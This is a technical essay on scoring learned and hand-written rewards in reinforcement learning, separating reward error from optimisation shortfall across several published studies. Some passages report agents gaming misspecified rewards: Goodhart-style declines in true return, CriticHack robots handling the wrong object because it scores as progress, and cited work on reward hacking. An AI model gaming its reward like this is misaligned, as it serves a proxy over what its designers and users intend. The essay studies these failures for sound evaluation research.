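One remedy is to add a constant to the potential. With 127 added, the reward is −0.40 for the step towards the goal and −2.30 for the step away from it, so a learner with zero starting values tries both and finds out which is better. Müller and Kudenko propose shifts of this kind, but they also identify a problem. The potential must be zero where the episode ends, so the step into the goal subtracts the full potential of the state before it. If that state has potential 126 and the goal reward is 1, the step's reward is 1 − 126 = −125. The learner will then avoid the goal until its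 estimates for everything else have fallen as low. For a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and zero starting values, Müller and Kudenko derive that potentials should lie between 0 and 1.

The same shaping can help one learner and hold back another that differs only in its starting values. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) takes this dependence into account when designing rewards. It treats informativeness, a reward's capacity to speed up learning, as separate from invariance. In one method, a teacher who knows the optimal policy keeps revising the reward to suit the learner's current policy. The experiments include groups of learners that start from different policies and so receive different rewards for the same task.

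Learning speed depends on the algorithm as well as the starting point. Koenig and Simmons (1996) show in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that an agent can further reduce the complexity of its search by learning a model of what its actions do. Georgiev and colleagues test an extreme version, which first explores a deterministic environment until it has a complete map and then computes the best route. On one grid, a learner of this type was about 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning and took about 1/23 as many actions. Its exploration doesn't depend on the rewards, so it needs the same number of steps in the environment under the goal reward and the step penalty.

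## How learning speed enters the normalised score

A low score can come from a wrong reward, from incomplete training or from both, and the lost ground-truth return splits into one term for each. Write J* for the highest ground-truth return any policy can earn, π_R̂ for a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and π̂ for the policy that training produced. Then

J* − J(π̂) = [J* − J(π_R̂)] + [J(π_R̂) − J(π̂)].

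The first bracket is the reward error, the ground-truth return an agent would lose even if it optimised the learned reward perfectly. The second is the optimisation shortfall, the difference in ground-truth return between the learned reward's optimal policy and the trained policy.

The reward error depends on the learned reward and the environment, but not on the algorithm, the budget or the random seed. It can't be negative, because no policy earns more than J*, and it is zero for every reward equivalent to the ground truth. Anything that makes one equivalent reward faster to learn than another, such as starting values or lookahead, affects only the shortfall.

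If the reference policy is optimal, the normalised return is 1 − (reward error + shortfall) / (J* − J(baseline)). A single score therefore determines only the sum of the two terms. Suppose the best return is 100 and the baseline earns 0. A score of 0.78 could then come from a reward error of 22 with no shortfall, a correct reward with a shortfall of 22, or a reward error of 60 with a shortfall of −38. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the sum, but doesn't show how much each term contributes.

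### When stopping early hides a fault

The shortfall can be negative because both of its returns are measured with the ground-truth reward. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward always scores at least as well as the trained policy on that reward, but it may score worse on the ground truth.

A method might learn the reward that gives the corridor robot an extra 0.2 per step until the episode ends. The optimal policy for this reward never docks and has a ground-truth return of 0, so the reward error is 0.81. An untrained robot that moves at random has a ground-truth return of 0.43. Its shortfall is therefore −0.43 and its total loss is only 0.38, which successful training would raise to 0.81.

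The ground-truth return often rises before it falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in small environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the ground truth, and mixed the two in different proportions to get wrong rewards at various distances from it. For each wrong reward, they used value iteration with known transitions to calculate a series of policies, from nearly random to fully optimal for that reward. Failures of trial-and-error learning therefore could not affect the results. The ground-truth return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. They measured the drop as the return at full optimisation minus the highest return along the way, which equals the lowest value of the shortfall in that series. The percentage depends on how they drew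 the rewards, so it does not estimate how often the drop occurs with rewards learned from data.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. The possible lists of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and optimising a reward means moving through the solid in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the directions for the wrong reward and the ground-truth reward are less than 90° apart, optimising the wrong reward raises both returns at first. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction can lower the ground-truth return.

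The same thing happens with ordinary training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that as an agent in an Atari game trained longer on a flawed reward, the true reward rose for a while and then declined. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used preferences to correct hand-written rewards and then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. Training for many more steps than the repair process had used made the new policies worse in a simulated glucose-control task but better in a pandemic simulation.

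They suggest retraining with the same number of steps as the repair process used. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs a working policy, but a good score after that many steps is weak evidence about the reward error. The decline in the glucose task may mean that the repaired reward still has a fault that shorter training did not expose, although training can also become unstable with a correct reward.

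A return that keeps rising doesn't rule out a fault either. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on rewards that a model computes from images. Task success rose during training, but the robots also acted on the wrong object more often. Handling the wrong object looked like progress, so it scored higher than most early failures, which made little progress. Training therefore replaced some low-scoring failures with successes and others with wrong-object failures. A ground-truth return that counts only successes would rise without showing the increase in wrong-object failures.

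### Ties between optimal policies

The split requires J(π_R̂) to be a single number, but a learned reward can have several optimal policies with different ground-truth returns. At the extreme, as Gleave and colleagues note, every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. With that reward, the reward error in the corridor could be anything from 0 to 0.81, depending on the policy chosen.

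Averaging over all the optimal policies is a convention for handling ties, and taking the worst of them would also be reasonable. With the average, an algorithm that happens to choose a better-than-average policy among those tied has a negative shortfall even if it has optimised the learned reward perfectly.

Near-ties cause more trouble in practice. Suppose a robot can take a parcel to the right address, for a ground-truth return of 100, or to the wrong one, for 0. The learned reward gives 1 for the right address and 1.001 for the wrong one, so the reward error is 100. If the learned reward gave 0.999 for the wrong address, the reward error would be 0. With either reward, a training run that comes within 1% of the best learned return could end at either address. So the reward error can depend on a difference too small to affect training.

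### Three rewards at two budgets

Suppose the best possible ground-truth return is 100 and the baseline policy earns 0. Reward A is correct but sparse. Reward B is equivalent to A and well shaped. Reward C is wrong but easy to learn, and its optimal policy earns a ground-truth return of 80. A researcher trains a policy on each, for 1 million steps and then for 10 million.

| Reward | Reward error | Return at 1 million steps | Shortfall | Return at 10 million steps | Shortfall |
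|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, sparse | 0 | 20 | 80 | 98 | 2 |
| B: equivalent to A, well shaped | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| C: wrong, easy | 20 | 78 | 2 | 80 | 0 |

At 1 million steps, C scores 0.78 and A scores 0.20, so a researcher who stopped there would reject A, which is correct, in favour of C, which is wrong. At 10 million steps, the ranking is reversed, with A at 0.98 and C at 0.80, although neither reward has changed.

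At the smaller budget, A and B are 75 points apart although they set the same task, while the flaw in C lowers its score by only 20 points. Most of the variation in scores therefore comes from differences in learning speed. At the larger budget, A and B are 2 points apart, and C's reward error accounts for nearly all of the remaining differences. A researcher who sees only the scores cannot tell which situation applies.

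### Dividing by a policy trained on the ground-truth reward

In the example so far, a score of 1 stands for the optimal policy, but it can also stand for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, defines the normalised return as the average return of the preference-based method divided by the average return of ordinary training on the ground-truth reward.

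Suppose the ground-truth reward in the invented example is fairly hard to learn, so a policy trained on it with the same algorithm reaches only 60 after 1 million steps. The scores at that point become 20/60 = 33% for A, 95/60 = 158% for B and 78/60 = 130% for C. The ground-truth reward, A and B are equivalent, yet they score 100%, 33% and 158%.

The denominator contains a shortfall of its own. With a baseline of 0, the score is

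(J* − reward error − shortfall) / (J* − reference shortfall),

where the reference has no reward error because it trained on the ground truth. The score exceeds 100% whenever the reward error and shortfall of the learned reward add up to less than the shortfall of the reference. For C, they add up to 22, against 40 for the reference.

A score above 100% means that, with this algorithm and budget, the learned reward produced a better policy than the ground-truth reward did. Someone limited to 1 million steps should therefore prefer C to the ground-truth reward. A score above 100% also proves that the reference policy was not optimal, and B's score shows that it fell at least 35 points short of optimal. It does not mean that the learned reward describes the task better than the ground-truth reward, because the ground-truth reward defines the task.

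The score can also fall while the policy improves. If the reference reaches a return of 100 after 10 million steps, C's score drops from 130% to 80% even though C's return has risen from 78 to 80.

Some published ratios of this kind exceed 1. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) lists ratios for a simulated walking task with error-free simulated preferences. Versions of PrefPPO, which trains policies with PPO, score 1.0 to 1.1, and versions of PEBBLE, which uses SAC, score 0.85 to 0.9. If each ratio divides a method's return by that of the same algorithm trained on the ground-truth reward, the PrefPPO agents do not necessarily walk better than the PEBBLE agents, because PPO may have earned a lower return than SAC when trained on the ground-truth reward.

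Dividing every return on a task by the same number doesn't change how methods rank on that task. It can change how they rank on an average over several tasks, because tasks where the ground-truth reward is hard to learn get more weight. Suppose a policy trained on the ground-truth reward reaches a return of 60 on one task and 100 on another, and the optimum is 100 on both. A method with returns of 78 and 70 then averages 100%, and a method with returns of 70 and 80 averages 98%. If returns are divided by the optimum instead, the second method is ahead by 75% to 74%.

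Lee and colleagues chose tasks with dense rewards, partly because sparse rewards raise separate exploration problems. Dense rewards make a very weak reference less likely, but they also make the 100% mark depend on how well the benchmark's designers shaped them.

Some researchers who use language models to write reward functions put the ground-truth reward at the bottom of the scale. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses the formula (Method − Sparse)/(Human − Sparse), where "Sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on the evaluation measure and "Human" is the score of one trained on a dense reward written by experts. *Eureka* (2023) uses the same two rewards for comparison. A reward that is exactly right but unshaped would score about 0 on this scale, because the scale measures how much of the benefit of expert shaping a new reward reproduces, which is reasonable if the goal is fast training.

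The scale becomes unstable, however, when the return from the sparse reward approaches the return from the human one. With A as the sparse reward and B as the human one, C scores (78 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 0.77 at 1 million steps and (80 − 98)/(100 − 98) = −9 at 10 million.

### What else changes the shortfall

The shortfall depends on the choice of network and training reward as well as the budget. *NormGym* (2026) tests agents that have to reach two goals without breaking social norms. With a sparse reward, an agent with a plain neural network achieved 10.7% task success in familiar layouts, and one with a convolutional network, a type suited to images and grids, achieved 16.0%. An extra reward for moves that brought the agent closer to its target raised these figures to 39.0% and 54.7%. The extra reward was not potential shaping, so it could have changed the best behaviour, but any harm from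 this was much smaller than the benefit of easier learning.

Hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, can suit one reward better than another. Lee and colleagues tuned all of theirs separately for each environment. If a researcher tunes the learning rate on the ground-truth reward and reuses it for the learned reward, the ground-truth reward has an advantage. Tuning it on the learned reward instead gives that reward the advantage.

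The training software may also alter the reward before the algorithm uses it. Many implementations of PPO divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. This removes the effect of a constant scale factor but not the effect of shaping, which changes how much returns vary. Some systems also subtract the average reward. This amounts to adding a constant, which can change the best behaviour when episodes can end, as with the corridor robot's extra 0.2. Others clip large rewards. If a learned reward gives 1 for a small parcel and 10 for a large one, clipping at 1 makes the parcels equal. The agent is then optimising a different reward from the one under evaluation. Any resulting loss counts as shortfall, but further training will not remove it.

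Random seeds matter most when some runs find the goal and others never do. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill found that returns in several of their settings were heavy-tailed or fell into two clusters. For their nine-seed comparison they therefore reported the interquartile mean, dropping the two best and two worst seeds and averaging the other five. Lee and colleagues also report the interquartile mean. It describes a typical run well, but it can leave out failed runs. If seven of nine seeds reach 98 and two stay at 0, the ordinary mean is 76 and the interquartile mean is 98.

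A normalised score can measure performance at the end of training or average it over the whole run. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) divides its method's performance by that of a SAC agent trained on the ground-truth reward, and averages this ratio over all training steps. On a window-opening task, the method reached 100% success but had a normalised score of only 0.55, because the average gives its slow early progress the same weight as its later performance.

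In the invented example, choosing between final return and average return over training is alone enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose returns start at 0 and rise linearly between the values in the table. After 10 million steps, A has a higher final return than C (98 against 80), but C has a higher average over all of training (75 against 54).

Returns recorded during training can also differ from those in a test of the same policy. In *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a simulated car learned to park. Its average score levelled off at about 50 during training, when it chose actions partly at random to explore. When the same policy acted without randomness in 1,000 test episodes, it scored 95.6.

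### Rankings that change with the algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well a ranking of rewards carries over from one training set-up to another, using hand-written rewards in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The ground-truth return is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

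They listed 5,196 such functions, leaving out some that were obviously wrong, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes. They then ranked the functions by the ground-truth return the agents accumulated throughout training. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The rankings for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 had a τ of 0.11, and those for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a τ of 0.07.

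The learning-rate result is cleaner evidence than the discount-factor result because the learning rate can change only the shortfall. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal for a reward, and therefore the reward error. Random differences between agents also push τ towards 0, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

In experiments with neural networks, they compared 107 expert-written rewards, all with the right optimal policy at least in easy layouts. They trained agents with PPO, A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly), Q-learning and DDQN (a variant of DQN). The reward rankings under PPO and A2C had a τ of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13.

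One reward gave a mean accumulated return of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Because Booth and colleagues had picked this case for its large gap, they ran it another 30 times. The means were then about 139,000 and 15,000. Chance had exaggerated the gap, but it was still large.

For a separate study of experts, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience from four US research universities, including 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They trained at least three agents and submitted their best combination. There was a $10 bonus for the ten agents with the highest accumulated return, so participants had a reason to prefer rewards that agents could learn from quickly. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could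 learn from the sparse reward.

Booth and colleagues report that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. That is 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward a participant had tried. They counted the submitted reward as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, training on a reward the participant had discarded yielded over 20,000 more points across 5,000 episodes.

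That is a low threshold, equal to four more steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, and participants who had tried many rewards had more chances to fail the test. Some gaps were far larger. One participant discarded a reward that earned 138,092 points with DDQN and submitted one that earned 1,031. The numbers in the submitted reward were 50 to 150 times larger than those in the discarded one, so scale may have contributed to the gap.

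Booth and colleagues also tested whether the submitted rewards were correct, without relying on trial-and-error training. They used value iteration to find a policy for each reward and checked whether it did as well as the optimal policy for the task. Value iteration leaves almost no shortfall from learning, so this test isolates errors in the reward. It showed that 53% of the experts (16 of 30) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in every layout. One participant gave the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty, but also a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty. The best policy for this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

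Many of the faults appeared only in some layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners. If Booth and colleagues had tested only the easy, adjacent-corner layouts, they would have missed the faults in 11 rewards, even with a perfect optimiser.

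## What happens when new policies are trained on learned rewards

Reward designers shaped the Hungry Thirsty rewards on purpose, but fitting a reward to data can shape it unintentionally. The learned reward can also be badly wrong wherever the data are thin. Both the shaping and the errors affect the return of a policy trained on that reward, so a surprising score can again come from reward error, optimisation shortfall or both.

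### Learned rewards that beat the ground truth

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and a set of Atari games without showing them the ground-truth reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. The method fitted a reward to these choices while it trained the policy, so the reward kept changing as new choices came in. In other runs, a simulated judge replaced the people and always chose the clip with more ground-truth reward.

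The aim was only to come close to agents trained on the ground-truth reward. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a short summary of the paper, calls it surprising that training on 1,400 simulated choices gave slightly better results on the robot tasks than training on the ground-truth reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car. But people gave credit for getting close to passing one, and agents trained on their choices outscored agents trained on the game's own score.

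Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were better shaped. People may give credit for progress, as in Enduro. The simulated judge doesn't, but a reward model fitted to its choices can still assign some reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

Like any score above 100%, these results prove that the agents trained on the ground-truth reward didn't fully optimise it, but they don't prove that shaping caused the higher scores. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and they adjusted the robot algorithm's bonus for varied actions because the reward was changing. Either step could have helped, and the results don't separate their effects from those of the learned rewards themselves.

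Human judgement usually brings no such gain. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, compared human and simulated choices on nine games. Human choices did better only in Beamrider, "probably because of implicit reward shaping by the human". They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, and told them that slow, controlled movements of the Reacher arm were better than fast, unstable ones. This advice could act as shaping, much as "standing upright" did for Ant, but the human ratings still led to slightly lower returns than simulated ratings.

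### How judging by regret produces shaping

Suppose the corridor robot moves from cell 0 to cell 1 in one clip and from cell 1 to cell 0 in another. Both clips earn a ground-truth reward of 0, so a judge who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either. Most people would choose the first because it brings the robot closer to the dock. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out what a reward model learns from people who judge like this.

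The usual method assumes that people compare the rewards inside the clips. It looks for a function r̂ that makes the observed choices likely when

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ₁ r̂ − Σ₂ r̂).

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the sums of r̂ over the steps of each clip, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns their difference into a probability.

Knox and colleagues suppose instead that people compare regret, meaning the return that the actions in a clip give up compared with acting optimally. Write Q*(s, a) for the best return obtainable after taking action a in state s. The action then gives up V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the optimal advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) with its sign reversed. People who prefer less regret choose clip 1 with probability

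σ(Σ₁ A* − Σ₂ A*).

This is the earlier formula with A* in place of r̂. Researchers who apply the usual method to such choices therefore estimate A* and mistake the result for a reward function.

Since Q*(s, a) is the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) over the states the action can lead to,

A*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

The expression in brackets is the ground-truth reward shaped with V*, the perfect potential discussed earlier. In the corridor, A* is 0 for every step to the right and −0.171 for the step from cell 1 back to cell 0, so a judge who compares clips by regret prefers the first one.

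With this potential, an agent can judge each action by its immediate reward alone. Knox and colleagues prove that A* therefore keeps the optimal policies of the ground-truth reward, whatever the discount factor. They also point out that training on A* is wasted effort, because an agent can take the action with the highest A* in each state.

Because of the average in the formula, A* depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads, which matters if the environment changes. If someone reverses the robot's controls, so that "right" moves it left, the shaped reward R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) still penalises moving away from the dock. But A*(s, a) still gives 0 for "right", so a robot trained on it would press "right" forever and bump into the wall. The reward error of A* rises from zero in the original corridor to its maximum in the altered one.

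To measure the effect on learning speed, Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, using the ground-truth reward, the exact A*, and an estimate of A* fitted to 100,000 simulated choices based on regret. The ground-truth reward already included a penalty of 1 per step, which made it a harder baseline to beat than a sparse reward, which almost any shaping would improve on. Agents learned fastest with the exact A*, next fastest with the estimate and slowest with the ground truth, and both differences were significant (p < 0.00003).

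The exact A* and the ground-truth reward have the same optimal policies in these grids, so the exact A* leads only because Q-learning falls further short of the optimum when trained on the ground-truth reward. Any reward error in the estimated A* would only have worsened its results. However, the speed-up may be inflated, because Knox and colleagues tuned Q-learning on ten of the estimated advantage functions, choosing settings with which it found an optimal policy, and then used the same settings for the ground-truth reward.

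These experiments simulated every choice, so they show what follows if people judge by regret, not that people do. Knox and colleagues cite their earlier work as evidence that people do, because regret predicted human choices there better than summed reward did. Regret also can't explain why the simulated judge succeeded in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, because that judge compared only the rewards inside the clips.

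### The constant that preferences leave open

An estimate of A* can rank the actions in every state correctly and still be a bad reward. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes both sums equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. Comparisons between such clips therefore can't determine the constant, and its fitted value is arbitrary.

Suppose the corridor estimate is A* plus 0.15 on every step until the episode ends. In cell 0, "right" is worth 0.15 and "left" 0.069. A robot that takes the action with the highest estimate in each cell still goes straight to the dock. A robot trained to maximise the discounted sum doesn't, because going straight to the dock gives 0.15 × 2.71 = 0.41, which is less than the 0.069/(1 − 0.9) = 0.69 it would get from bumping into the wall forever.

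Knox and colleagues analyse the problem in terms of loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, a loop with a positive total reward is worth repeating forever, so the optimal policy never finishes the task. If all loops have negative total rewards, the optimal policy always finishes, even in a task where carrying on would be better.

They tested this on 90 grids of at most five cells by two, varying the number of choices, the clip length and the noise level, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run they compared taking the action with the highest estimated value in each state with treating the same estimate as a reward to maximise over time. The two policies performed differently in only 75 runs. The loop totals correctly predicted which policy would do better in 73 of these, and in the other two both policies were close to optimal.

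The policies were computed with value iteration, so the bad results come from errors in the learned reward, and further training would not have helped. A learned reward can therefore be both very easy to optimise and wrong, with both properties coming from the same estimate of A*.

Subtracting the highest value in each state from all the values in that state fixes the problem, and the two uses then performed identically in all 90 grids. Knox and colleagues advise against doing this because it can change the optimal policies if people were actually comparing summed rewards. They prefer to let clips run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step, because choices between such clips carry information about the constant. In 30 larger grids, this moved the highest estimate in each state towards 0, though not all the way.

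Making every episode the same length also removes much of the danger, since the agent can no longer gain or lose by ending early. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often use fixed-length tasks.

### Rewards that fail with a new policy

The errors so far have come from a constant, but they can also come from the source of the clips people judge. The policy trained alongside a learned reward produces most of these clips, and they show less poor behaviour as that policy improves, whereas a new policy begins by behaving poorly.

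In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when new policies are trained on learned rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose ground-truth reward is its forward speed minus a cost for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 simulated choices, but the original policy's total step budget while the reward was being learned varied from 1 million to 8 million. For each budget, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new SAC policies on each, for a total of 50 per budget.

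With larger budgets, the original policies earned higher ground-truth returns, but the new policies earned lower ones. A researcher who looked only at the original policies would have concluded that the learned rewards were improving.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that this happened because the reward models overfitted to fast running and gave poor guidance to policies that couldn't yet run. In an example with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed fast running, whereas in one with 1 million steps they ranged from slow to fast.

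The learned reward might rank fast running highest but give an untrained policy too little guidance to reach it, which would be an optimisation shortfall. A reward model trained on few bad clips might also overrate some strange movement, which would be reward error. The HalfCheetah results fit both explanations and don't show how much each contributed. It would help to know how much learned reward the new policies collected. If they collected less than the original policy does under the same frozen reward, they failed to optimise it.

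In their grid experiments, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward directly, which makes the results easier to interpret. One environment was a 20×20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the task was to stay in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outside room, and the reward models could assign almost any value to it.

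With a single neural network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The networks had given some outside cells a higher reward than any cell inside, and the new policies went there. Errors in the learned rewards caused these low returns, since there was no policy training that could have failed.

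Averaging five networks removed these failures. The networks had learned from different samples of the choices and tended to make different mistakes outside that data, so the average had fewer extreme values. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so their returns did not reveal the difference that determined whether new policies succeeded.

McKinney and colleagues repeated the test with different amounts of training in a second grid, a 10×10 room with a reward in one corner. Training the original policy for longer did not harm the new policies, even though a direct comparison showed the learned rewards moving away from the ground truth after 400,000 steps. Retraining did not reveal this change because the change did not alter the behaviour that the rewards favoured in that room. The trouble seen in HalfCheetah disappeared here, where the policies were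 calculated, which could mean that it was mostly shortfall. This is weak evidence, though, because the room is also a far simpler task.

### Adding shaping to a reward learned from demonstrations

If poor guidance is the problem, adding potential shaping to the frozen reward should help. Shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, so any improvement must come from reducing the shortfall. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *EvIL* on rewards learned from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning).

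They started from a standard method that alternately adjusts the reward so that the expert's demonstrations score higher than the current policy, and trains the policy a little on the new reward. The method adjusts the reward based on the expert's return minus the policy's return. Shaping cancels out of this difference, as it does in the normalised return, so the method cannot distinguish a well-shaped reward from a badly shaped one.

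New policies trained on the final rewards did badly, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. On Ant their ground-truth return was negative, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid it stopped rising well below the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues think the policies may have been stuck in local optima that no amount of training would overcome. Taken alone, these results also mix the quality of the rewards with how easy they are to learn from.

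They then used five reward models instead of one, trained them on runs from all past policies as well as the latest one, and occasionally restarted the policies from scratch. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did far better, given enough time.

Restarting the policies mattered most. With five reward models and policies, the learned reward's correlation with the ground-truth reward on states that the policies visited was 0.14 for the standard method and 0.67 with all the changes. Removing restarts from the full method reduced the correlation to 0.25, and adding only restarts to the standard method raised it to 0.63. This fits McKinney and colleagues' suspicion about HalfCheetah, because restarted policies keep supplying the reward model with behaviour from early in training. But the correlations can't show how much of the gain came from lower reward error, because an equivalent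 reward can also correlate poorly with the ground truth if shaping changes the reward for individual steps.

In the last stage, the shaping experiment, Sapora and colleagues represented the potential Φ by a neural network and improved it by trial and error. In each round they made 64 slightly different copies of the potential, trained a new policy with each, and added up the returns each policy earned during training. They then shifted Φ towards the copies that had led to fast learning. They measured returns with the learned reward, because the ground truth would be unknown in a real application. Obtaining one potential took 300 rounds and 19,200 policies, many of them trained for only part of a normal run. The researchers see a use for this method where trials are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on the real robot.

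New policies learned much faster with the evolved shaping in all four environments. They matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the standard method's reward.

Among this section's experiments on simulated robots, the comparison with and without the evolved potential gives the clearest evidence of optimisation shortfall. Both sets of policies trained on the same learned reward, so the reward error was the same and only the shaping differed. (The shaping terms add up to zero over an episode only without discounting, so a training algorithm that discounts future rewards could still treat the two versions slightly differently.) A researcher who had scored the unshaped rewards would have blamed them for losses that a better potential could remove.

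The method also sped up training on the ground-truth reward, so the benchmarks' own rewards are not as easy to train on as they could be. Shaping could reduce the shortfall of a reference policy trained on them for a limited time.

Sapora and colleagues also tried a more obvious potential, the value estimates that the expert learned during training. Adding these to the learned reward helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They attribute the slowdown to the estimates being accurate only for states that an expert visits, while a policy early in training mostly visits other states. The estimates also predict returns under the ground-truth reward, but the new policies were training on the learned reward.

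### Training for longer on a repaired reward

Continuing to train is a less demanding way to look for a shortfall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their study of repairing hand-written rewards with preferences. Their method adds a correction to the original reward, learned by comparing runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy. The user supplies the reference policy, which could be one trained to imitate a few expert demonstrations.

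The original rewards had known faults. In a pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the reward gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

For the retraining test, they froze the repaired rewards and trained three new policies per environment, each with a different random seed. In the pandemic, diabetes and motorway traffic simulations, the new policies achieved returns close to those of policies trained on the ground-truth reward. These rewards passed the test that the HalfCheetah rewards had failed. Much longer training then improved the policies in the pandemic simulation, made them worse in the diabetes simulation, and did not make them worse in the traffic simulation.

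In the pandemic simulation, the loss shrank with further training while the reward stayed the same, so some of the earlier loss came from incomplete optimisation. The decline in the diabetes simulation could come from the reward or from unstable training. Continuing to train a policy on the ground-truth reward for equally long would help to distinguish the two, because a decline there too would suggest that the training algorithm was the cause.

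Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward error alone. Once the best policy for the repaired reward stops changing between rounds of repair, it earns at least as much ground-truth return as the reference policy, so the reward error is no larger than the reference policy's own shortfall from the optimal return. The proof assumes that people judge by regret without mistakes and compare every pair of relevant runs. It also assumes that each round finds an optimal policy for the current reward, which training can't guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover the diabetes result, because the simulated judges in the experiments compared returns, and did so with some randomness.

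### Better alignment, lower return

The retraining experiments by Kharyal and colleagues let us compare how fast and how far policies improved on rewards from their method, R4, and from the older rating-based method, RbRL. On the inverted double pendulum, a balancing task, the final returns were 9,212 for R4 and 8,486 for RbRL, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). But the area under the learning curve, which adds up returns over all of training, was more than twice as large for R4.

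Dividing the area under a return curve by the final return gives a rough measure of how early the curve rises. On the pendulum, this ratio is 48 for R4 and 24 for RbRL. Policies trained on the two rewards reached similar final returns at very different speeds, so most of the difference during training was optimisation shortfall.

HalfCheetah is less clear. R4 led by 3,638 to 1,746 at the end (p = 0.07), and the ratios are 78 and 43. The RbRL policies rose late and may still have been improving when training stopped, so some of their final deficit is probably shortfall, but the figures can't show how much.

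In a second set of experiments, Kharyal and colleagues trained policies while the learned rewards were still changing. They compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). For three tasks they also report an alignment score, which ranges from −1 if the learned and ground-truth rewards rank a set of runs in opposite orders to 1 if they rank them in the same order. The table shows these scores and the final ground-truth returns.

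| Method | Walker-walk: alignment | Return | Cheetah-run: alignment | Return | Humanoid-stand: alignment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

On Walker-walk, the five methods rank in the same order by alignment and by return. On Humanoid-stand, R4 is far ahead on both measures, and the other methods made almost no progress, so their order means little.

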